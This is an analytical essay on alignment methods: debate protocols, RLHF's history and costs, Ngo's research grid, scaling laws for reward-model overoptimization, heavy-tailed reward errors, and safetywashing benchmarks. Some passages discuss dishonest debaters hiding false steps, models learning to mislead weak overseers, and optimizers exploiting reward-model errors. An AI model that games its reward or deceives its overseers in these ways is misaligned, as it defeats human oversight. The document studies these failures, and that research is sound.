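The example of the primes shows a gap in the theory. The debate takes 200 rounds, but Alice has to know the true count before she can defend it, and no real system can carry out 2^100 steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a little more work than solving the problem would take, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. For a calculation of T steps that uses an amount S of memory, one of their protocols needs on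 the order of T log T steps from the debaters and S log T from the judge. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the calculation is. A rater could then check a long contract by judging a few disputed sentences instead of reading all of it. Other protocols allow for human judgements that vary at random, and the researchers checked the main theorem about these in the proof assistant Lean.

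Brown-Cohen and colleagues also clarified what competition adds to the older theory. Results like Shamir's apply to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, and fail once the calculation has to consult a black box such as human judgement. Two competing provers make efficient checking possible again, but only if they can write out their reasoning in steps that careful people could in principle have checked in full. This seems to me the best evidence that debate contained a new idea, although that took five years to become clear.

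*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscation, where a dishonest debater hides a false step in an argument too tangled for an honest opponent to find it. Another theory paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, followed in early 2026. Debate is more novel than RLHF because it solves a problem that nobody could solve before. But so far the solution is a set of theorems about idealized judges, and we can't infer from its novelty how real judges will perform.

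### What the engineering was worth

Work that makes an old idea practical can be judged by what a unit of feedback costs, how reliably the method works, how large a system it can handle, who adopts it, and what other people can build with it. Each of these should be compared with the best cheap alternative, because almost any engineering looks valuable compared with doing nothing.

The 2017 paper gives unusually clear figures on cost. Contractors compared pairs of one- or two-second clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. The simulated robots needed 700 comparisons and the Atari games 5,500. For Atari, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the American minimum wage, or less than a cent each, compared with $25 for a day of computing. They also estimated that learning a separate reward model had cut the human effort roughly a thousandfold.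 They concluded that there was little point in reducing that effort much further, since the computing already cost about as much as the people did.

Some of the saving in human effort came from showing people short clips. Akrour and colleagues had asked for preferences between entire attempts at a task. By using clips instead, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort. Clips could also be too short, because raters then spent most of their time working out what was going on. Without such details the method would still have required too much human effort, though they don't amount to a new theory.

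Reliability was more mixed. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, though the training was less stable. Atari games were harder, and in Qbert the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, human feedback did better than the standard training it was compared with, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, while the game gives no credit until the player passes one.

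Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to language models with 175 billion parameters. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The usual steps of RLHF followed, and the contractors ranked the outputs. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

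Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons (±3 points). The figure fell to 71 percent (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so a better prompt alone could provide some of the improvement. Raters also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. Raters who had supplied no training data liked it about as much as those who had, but Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to target the preferences of a specific group of people, not to have captured human values in general.

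A stricter baseline is the model from the imitation stage, which had only learned from the contractors' examples. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of comparisons with it. Under the usual formula for preferences, that win rate corresponds to a gap of 1 between the two models' scores, which is substantial but much smaller than the difference between a useless model and a useful one.

Another old alternative is to generate many outputs and keep the one that scores highest. In the discussion under Buck's post, Marks used the toy model of truth and persuasiveness to show why developers might not be satisfied with this. Suppose persuasiveness is what we want, and the persuasive module produces an average amount μ of it. To match a model trained to use only that module, one would have to generate on the order of e^(μ²) outputs for each one kept, or about 8,000 when μ = 3. Reinforcement learning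 lets developers do the searching once, during training, which makes much stronger optimization practical but also makes overoptimization practical.

Developers adopted RLHF widely after ChatGPT and have since replaced many of its parts. Other models now make many of the judgements that people used to make. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and for mathematics and code developers often reward answers that pass an automatic check. But developers have generally kept the broad sequence, in which a model learns from a large body of text, then imitates good answers, and then learns from evaluations of its own answers. RLHF therefore does well as feasibility engineering. Its adoption shows that developers found it useful, but they would have adopted a purely commercial improvement just as quickly.

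### Christiano's defence

The hardest thing to judge about RLHF is what it made possible next, and Christiano's case depends on that. In 2023 he defended the work he had done on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He started from the view that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into serious trouble. But he recalled that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more boring reasons, so they took little interest in the deeper problems.

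He argued for putting a basic solution in place first partly because it would help persuade people. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw of RLHF before anyone has built RLHF, especially when existing models have plenty of ordinary faults that it would fix. Once it exists, researchers can watch it fail and learn which of their predictions were right. He thought people in AI safety were taking some weak arguments about those failures too seriously. More ambitious proposals also need many of the same components, above all a way to learn from an overseer whose time is expensive.

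The debate paper provides some support for this. Irving and colleagues proposed to save human time by training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as in the 2017 work. Irving had joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. But this is evidence of a shared plan more than of a result. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers, and the experiment with digits had no human judge, so it didn't need a model of human judgement.

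The plan also went more slowly than Christiano had hoped. He wanted a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, and both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. He later conceded that most of the follow-up work went poorly on models as large as GPT-3 and seemed to start working only after GPT-3. He had expected debate and related methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He thought the most compelling argument against his work was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that work at a smaller scale.

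Christiano wrote that each RLHF project needs an argument that it helps with important failures, and that the field should reject a vague association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. He was more enthusiastic about training systems to answer correctly where people cannot easily judge the result, and about cases in which a model appears to have information that it leaves out of its answers. He also suggested creating small, controlled examples of the failures that people fear in stronger systems. On this view, a more polished assistant would count as alignment progress only if somebody could name the failure that the polish addressed.

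### Whether RLHF did more harm than good

One commenter had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed obstacles to selling language models. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF because he saw no other substantial difference from GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

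Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many more people to use, and people had not yet noticed the progress since GPT-3. He thought that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. The commenter took total investment in AI to be between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Because he thought this money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does, he estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks, and his own work from 2017 to 2020 by perhaps a few days.

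Nobody can know what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF, but the InstructGPT results suggest that imitation was not quite as close a substitute as Christiano implied. Average preferences may also miss what matters most to a company. Another participant guessed that RLHF and imitation differ little in how well they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones, which can decide whether a product is fit for release. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for aggressive replies, and the first commenter took this as evidence of what happens without RLHF. The evidence was weak, because outsiders were only guessing how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and Christiano thought the company had simply done the supervised training badly.

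RLHF could have made little difference to products and still been valuable for safety if its value lies in tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate. A contractor can write a good answer to an ordinary question, so training a chatbot to imitate such answers works fairly well. Nobody can write model answers for a system that knows more than they do, so research on supervising such a system has to start from evaluating its answers.

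Another objection is that RLHF hides problems. It removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good, so developers may feel safe and stop looking for a deeper solution. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that developers who didn't have it would use other superficial fixes. He also argued that RLHF makes the dangerous failures easier to study, because researchers can train a model with a weak overseer, let it learn to mislead that overseer, and have a stronger one check the outputs. This last argument is good when a stronger overseer exists, but it helps much less with systems that nobody can check, which are the ones the objection is mainly about.

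Christiano also accepted that if no method based on human evaluation could ever align advanced systems, RLHF would not have been a first step towards anything, and most of its supposed benefits would disappear. But he did not believe that all such methods must fail. He thought that the serious difficulties begin at some unknown point beyond human ability, and that whether systems will become deceptive despite simple precautions is an open empirical question. How much credit the engineering of RLHF deserves for later work therefore depends on a forecast of whether methods based on human evaluation can align advanced systems.

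### Ngo's grid

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to avoid such forecasts. He argued that "alignment" and "capabilities" are mainly properties of AI systems, and that sorting research by which of the two it improves causes confusion. The effects of good research are hard to predict, and much alignment work has also made systems more capable. RLHF, for example, made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, depending on how difficult they expect alignment to be. And much machine learning research improves performance only on narrow tasks, so he would count it as neither alignment nor capabilities research.

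Ngo proposed to classify research by its approach. One axis runs from the average case to the worst case, which for him means serious misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mainly when a model expects nobody to notice. The other runs from engineering, which tries to make things work, to science, which tries to understand them. He divided science further by borrowing from the history of psychology. Behaviourists study how training affects what a system does, while cognitivists study the internal processes behind it. Each cell of the grid has a typical example:

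| | Engineering | Behaviourist science | Cognitivist science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | Scaling | Optimization science | Concept-based interpretability |
| Pessimistic case | RLHF | Scalable oversight | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Worst case | Adversarial robustness | AI control | Agent foundations |

Scaling means building larger models, and adversarial robustness means resistance to inputs designed to cause failures. Scalable oversight covers methods, such as debate, for supervising work that people cannot judge unaided. AI control aims to prevent harm even from a system with bad intentions. Interpretability studies what goes on inside a network, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents. Ngo defined capabilities research as work near the top left corner of the table and alignment research as work near the bottom right. RLHF and debate are in the same row,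 with debate one column closer to the alignment end.

A later reviewer thought the axes were roughly right but suggested changes. The reviewer would replace the distinction between cognitivist and behaviourist research with whether research explains the mechanism or only records a pattern, since one can adjust the inside of an algorithm without understanding it. The reviewer would also replace the worst-case axis with whether a method is robust enough for situations where even one failure would be unacceptable. A fragile method is acceptable if one can repair the system after each mistake. A third axis would be whether research helps us understand the human side of alignment as well as the machine, because people are often confused about their own preferences. Finally, the reviewer suggested precision, but wondered whether robustness already requires it.

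In the comments on Ngo's post, one commenter preferred to define alignment research by the researcher's goals. Ngo objected that people should judge the research, not the researcher's motives. Otherwise, he said, someone could read everything that Chris Olah, a leading figure in interpretability, has written about neural networks and still not know whether it was alignment research. The commenter answered that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects, and that he wanted to advise researchers, not decide who gets grants. He also thought that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations might be harmful. Ngo agreed that the feasibility of a research direction should count as well as its place on the grid.

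That concession matters when using the grid to judge a technique. Ngo designed it for choosing what to work on, before the results are known, so a major success and a complete failure in mechanistic interpretability belong in the same cell. A single technique can also produce several kinds of research. The 2017 paper did engineering when it reduced the cost of a comparison to under a cent, and something closer to behaviourist science when it traced the endless volleys in Pong to a reward model that had stopped learning.

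The grid is more useful when applied to the evidence for a technique. InstructGPT's 85 percent is an average over ordinary prompts, so it belongs in the top row, no matter how worried its developers were about rare failures. In the stricter debate experiment, the researchers let the liar try all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any fooled the judge. The 88.9 percent is therefore a worst case over lies but an average over images.

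## Measuring how much optimization a technique withstands before it fails

The defender of RLHF in 2022 held that rewards learned from people can withstand more optimization than earlier rewards before the results turn bad. Testing such a claim requires a measure of how much optimization a model has undergone and a way to observe the gold reward, which is hidden in ordinary training.

### KL divergence as an amount of optimization

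Researchers usually measure optimization by how far a model's behaviour has moved from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each output x, one divides the probability P(x) that the trained model produces it by the probability Q(x) that the original model produces it. One then takes the logarithm and averages over the trained model's outputs:

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

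If training changed nothing, the KL divergence is 0. Suppose the trained model gives only answers from the original model's best 1 percent, in the same proportions as before. Each of those answers is now 100 times as likely, so the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats. In RLHF, developers normally penalize the model for drifting from the original by a multiple of the KL divergence.

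KL is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling, which means generating n outputs from the original model and keeping the one with the highest reward model score. The usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.2 nats for 64 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reported that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, which is an early estimate of how much optimization RLHF can withstand.

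### An experiment in which the gold reward is visible

Tracing the whole rise and fall of the gold reward would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this model, always preferring the output with the higher gold score, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

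In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of KL, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, they found that two formulas fitted the curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a is how fast the gold score improves at first, and b is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, a small success of the kind Lakatos asked of a research programme.

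The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of ad − bd² is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope of ad − bd·log d is a − b − b·log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. All the gain is lost when R returns to zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/4b | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
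| Distance d at which no gain is left | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| KL at that point, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |
| Share of the peak gain at half the peak's distance | 75% | about 85% |

With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or KL 4, which takes about 147 samples. The gain there is one standard deviation of the gold score. At KL 16, or about 24 million samples, the chosen output is on average no better than a random one. If a better reward model halved b, the gain would instead peak at KL 16, at two standard deviations.

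With reinforcement learning, the KL at the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so small errors in the fit change the prediction a lot. If a/b is 4, misjudging it by 10 percent changes the predicted KL by a factor of about 2.2. Training right up to the predicted peak would therefore require very good estimates. Stopping well short is safer and loses little, as the last row of the table shows.

### What moved the peak

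Larger proxies withstood more optimization. As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while for reinforcement learning a hardly changed. The amount of data also mattered, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not bring the peak noticeably closer. The larger model started out better and gained less from the optimization.

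Most surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty for drifting did not improve the gold score a model could reach at a given KL. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. They warned that this might depend on their settings. If the result holds generally, the penalty can keep optimization within the amount a reward model withstands, but it does not increase that amount.

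Fresh human feedback might increase it. If developers stop k times on the way to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, and if a and b stay the same each time and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gains a term:

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The peak then moves k times further out, and the gain there is k times as large. This scaling can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues did not test it, but it suggests that the timing of feedback may matter as much as the amount.

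The gold score falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the model being optimized moves away from the outputs that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better among those outputs, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly but doesn't make it fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, picking outputs with high proxy scores partly selects for noise that happens to be positive, and each point of proxy gain brings only half a point of gold.

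Methods without a separate reward model also get worse when optimized too far. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three of them, including direct preference optimization (DPO). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the penalty was loosened. In many runs with a loose penalty, the model performed best only a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data.

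The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for either equation. IPO, one of the three methods, showed little or no decline in the largest model, so tolerance for optimization can depend substantially on the method.

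### Why more comparisons help so slowly

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, in which the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They derived this from a very simple model. There are many possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. A system sees M comparisons, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and has to pick a suitable response while staying within K nats of the original model on average. However cleverly it uses the comparisons,

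gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K comes from a general inequality about KL divergence. A model that picks responses without regard to reward has an average gain of zero, and moving K nats away from it can raise that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This accounts for the square root of KL that Gao and colleagues found in their data.

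The limit from M is easier to see. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and there is no reason to expect a response that appears in none of them to be better or worse than average. The most any system can do is find the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. There are at most about 2pM of these, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

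A system can come close to this limit by taking about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair to get a complete ranking, and picking the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. For large M and K, this comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Aouad and colleagues proved that the same rate of growth holds when the labels are noisy.

The maximum gain grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 1 and a generous KL budget, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and 1,000,000 allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises the maximum by only about 38 percent. Allowing a gain of 10σ would take at least 2.6 × 10²¹ comparisons. The KL budget that the data can support grows as log(pM), so each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

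To test this on real models, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses, chose among them by best-of-n, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized version of training with a KL penalty.

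The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0 percent for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √(log M). The two curves have nearly the same shape because log M only doubles over this range. The square root fit better for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies. Each fit also had two free constants, so the experiment tested the shape of the growth but not the height of the ceiling.

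The theory describes an ideal user of the data, whose gain levels off when the comparisons run out, but a real proxy passes its peak and then gets worse. The theory also leaves out some of what makes reward models useful. Real rewards are not independent, so learning that one polite answer is good tells you something about the next, and the fraction p represents this only crudely. The bound also applies to comparisons chosen in advance, so it doesn't rule out possible gains from collecting feedback during training.

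Even so, the result is relevant to the defender's hope that better versions of RLHF would withstand even more optimization. Buying more labels of the same kind looks like a very slow way to achieve that, which is some reason to look for better judges or a different kind of feedback.

### Why two KL figures may not be comparable

A technique that withstands 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model under one optimizer may be no more tolerant than one that withstands 5 nats under another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to achieve the same improvement and to do the same damage. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its KL grows only with log n. Reinforcement learning changes the model a little at each step, building on the previous step, and its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

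Some of that movement has nothing to do with reward. A model might start writing "whilst" instead of "while", which raises KL without changing either score. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely raising KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL therefore works for comparing reward models under one optimizer, but not for ranking optimizers.

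The formula for the KL of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, can overstate the true value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the reward model scores yes higher. Taking more samples can at most double the probability of yes, from one half to one, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats for 64 samples and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when each individual output is so unlikely that the samples almost never repeat, which is usual for long answers but not for short ones.

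### Who checks the gold standard

In these experiments the "true" reward is another trained network. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp the ball is an example of such a mismatch, because the human judgements were wrong. An experiment with a gold reward model can show how fast a proxy diverges from that model, but the claim that human approval diverges from human interests in a similar way needs a separate argument.

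Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared language models that wrote out their reasoning before judging short stories ("thinking" judges) with models that gave only a verdict ("answer-only" judges). The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes for stories, which agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs of stories.

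The thinking judges agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed set of stories. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train other models, the models trained by answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. They also lost less between that peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points on a chess-style rating, compared with 130 for models trained by thinking judges. One thinking judge gave better results when taken from an earlier point in its training, when it agreed with the gold standard 79.2 percent of the time, than from a later point, when it agreed 82.3 percent of the time. Researchers therefore can't infer how much optimization a reward model can withstand from its accuracy, and have to measure it by optimizing against the model.

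The ranking may not hold under a different gold standard, because the gold model was itself an answer-only judge and may favor the same stories as similar judges. When the researchers had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the answer-only side's best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold standard rated that checkpoint highly because it compared stories only two at a time, whereas anyone who read ten of them would have noticed the repetition.

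### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

The smooth curves also depend on what kinds of error the reward model makes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL with no improvement in true quality.

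A trained model can raise its average reward while staying close to the original model by producing enormous scores very rarely. Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above t is e^(−√t), which is heavy-tailed. If the trained model scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred, its average reward rises by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.26 nats. If it instead scores above a million one time in 100,000, it again gains at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.01 nats, so bigger errors can be exploited with less divergence. If the chance were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, both options would require about 10 nats. The sentence wrongly scored at 100,000 in the earlier example is an error of the dangerous, heavy-tailed kind.

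Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. They also found two open reward models mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for token sequences with very high scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised reward by less than 0.03 points.

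If reward models have light-tailed errors, the gold score should have kept rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and they give an example in which this dependence alone causes a decline. In the example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of the average, and those errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But because they spread more widely than quality itself, nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling outputs that the reward model has badly overrated. As one selects harder for high scores, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to that of a random output.

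Developers could replace KL with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare, drastic changes. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of P(x)/Q(x), whereas KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. In the example with e^(−√t), scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred requires an order-2 divergence of about 22, and scoring above a million one time in 100,000 requires about 977, so bigger errors are now harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The limit contains the damage, but it also restricts how much the model can improve, because it holds the model close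 to its starting point.

A smooth curve reflects only the errors that the optimizer found. Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences. A stronger optimizer may find an error that theirs missed, and we could not have predicted it from the earlier curve.

### Catastrophes that the curve may miss

A decline in average quality is also different from a disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective will cause a disaster. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. A robot controlled by a random network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic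 if it falls below a threshold between these two outcomes.

Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to keep a very capable system above the threshold. The minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Comparing two outputs supplies at most one bit of this information.

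In the same model, however little information the designer provides, there is some objective for which a limited amount of optimization is better than doing nothing, as long as the designer's starting options are not all equally good. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It resembles the rise that Gao and colleagues measured, and it means that further optimization can still lead to catastrophe after an initial improvement.

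Whether the theorem applies to real systems depends mainly on its assumption that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. An extension lets a system generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human preferences seem much more regular than that, and reward models are meant to learn such regularities. The theorem also assumes that the objective is fixed in advance, whereas Marklund and colleagues propose updating it as the system acts. The theorem is more useful for explaining how competence could turn a flawed objective into a disaster than for predicting that it will.

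There are two more ordinary reasons to expect trouble outside the measured range. First, Gao and colleagues pointed out that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the trends might not hold once models can. Second, the curves show averages. If one output in 100,000 is disastrous, a test of 10,000 outputs will contain none of these about 90 percent of the time, and the average will look fine.

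### When a tolerance is close to what is needed

To judge whether a technique tolerates enough optimization, we need to estimate how much is needed. We can use KL to calculate a minimum. Suppose people can recognize work that is good enough for some purpose, such as a sound piece of alignment research, and the original model produces it once in 20,000 attempts. A model that produces it every time must be at least log 20,000, or about 10 nats, away from the original. If the original model would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, the minimum is 46 nats. Real training will need more than the minimum, but we can still use the estimate to tell whether the requirement is close to a technique's measured tolerance or far beyond it.

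The height of the peak matters as well as its position. A reward model could withstand a lot of optimization but produce only a small gain, in which case no stopping point would give a good enough result. So the gold score should reach the required level at a distance well short of the peak, in a test with the same optimizer and original model as in the intended use.

The case would be much stronger if the researchers had predicted the curve beyond the range of their data and then confirmed the prediction, as Gao and colleagues did from 6 to 10 nats. The gold standard should include people with plenty of time, or tasks whose answers are known, and a second, unrelated judge should agree with it. Someone should also have searched deliberately for terrible outputs with high scores, since random sampling will miss the rare ones. A stronger model needs its own tests, because the same figures may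 not hold for it.

RLHF is some way from meeting this standard. The figure of about 10 nats was for tasks like summarization, and none of these studies estimates how much optimization automating alignment research would require. They also don't test the defender's 2022 comparison, because they compare reward models with one another and not with hand-written rewards or curiosity bonuses. The defender is very probably right about that comparison, since nobody has a hand-written formula for a good summary.

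## Separating a safety gain from a general gain in capability

A critic of RLHF complained in 2022 that, by a loose enough standard, every gain in capability solves an alignment problem. The same complaint applies to many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model recognizes the moral considerations in everyday situations. Larger models usually do better on it, as they do on most tests of understanding, so a developer can report progress in machine ethics just by training a larger model.

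*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term to mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, which can happen without dishonesty. Work by a well-known safety team tends to pass as safety work whatever it contains, and companies and grant applicants have reasons to describe their results in terms of safety. Ren and colleagues want researchers to aim for differential safety progress, an improvement in safety beyond what a general gain in capability would bring.

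### Comparing safety scores with a capabilities score

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* uses the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, to find out which benchmarks make it easy to present general capability gains as safety progress.

1. **Build a matrix.** Each row is a model and each column a benchmark. Rescaling every column to mean 0 and variance 1 stops a benchmark from counting for more just because its scores are more spread out.
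2. **Extract a capabilities score.** The first principal component is the set of weights w, with squares summing to 1, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The capabilities score of model i is its weighted total, C_i = Σ B_ij · w_j.
3. **Compare rankings.** For each safety benchmark, one ranks the models by safety and by capabilities score and calculates the Spearman correlation between the rankings. Identical orders give 100 percent and opposite orders give −100 percent.

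A single component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance in the chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The capabilities score was −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 4.58 for Llama-3 70B.

Even when capability and safety have a correlation of 80 percent, a more capable model can score lower on safety than a less capable one. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is exactly 80 percent. Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent, and that the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. They counted correlations below 40 percent as low.

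A higher score always means a safer model in these results, so a negative correlation means that the more capable models were less safe.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Producing answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
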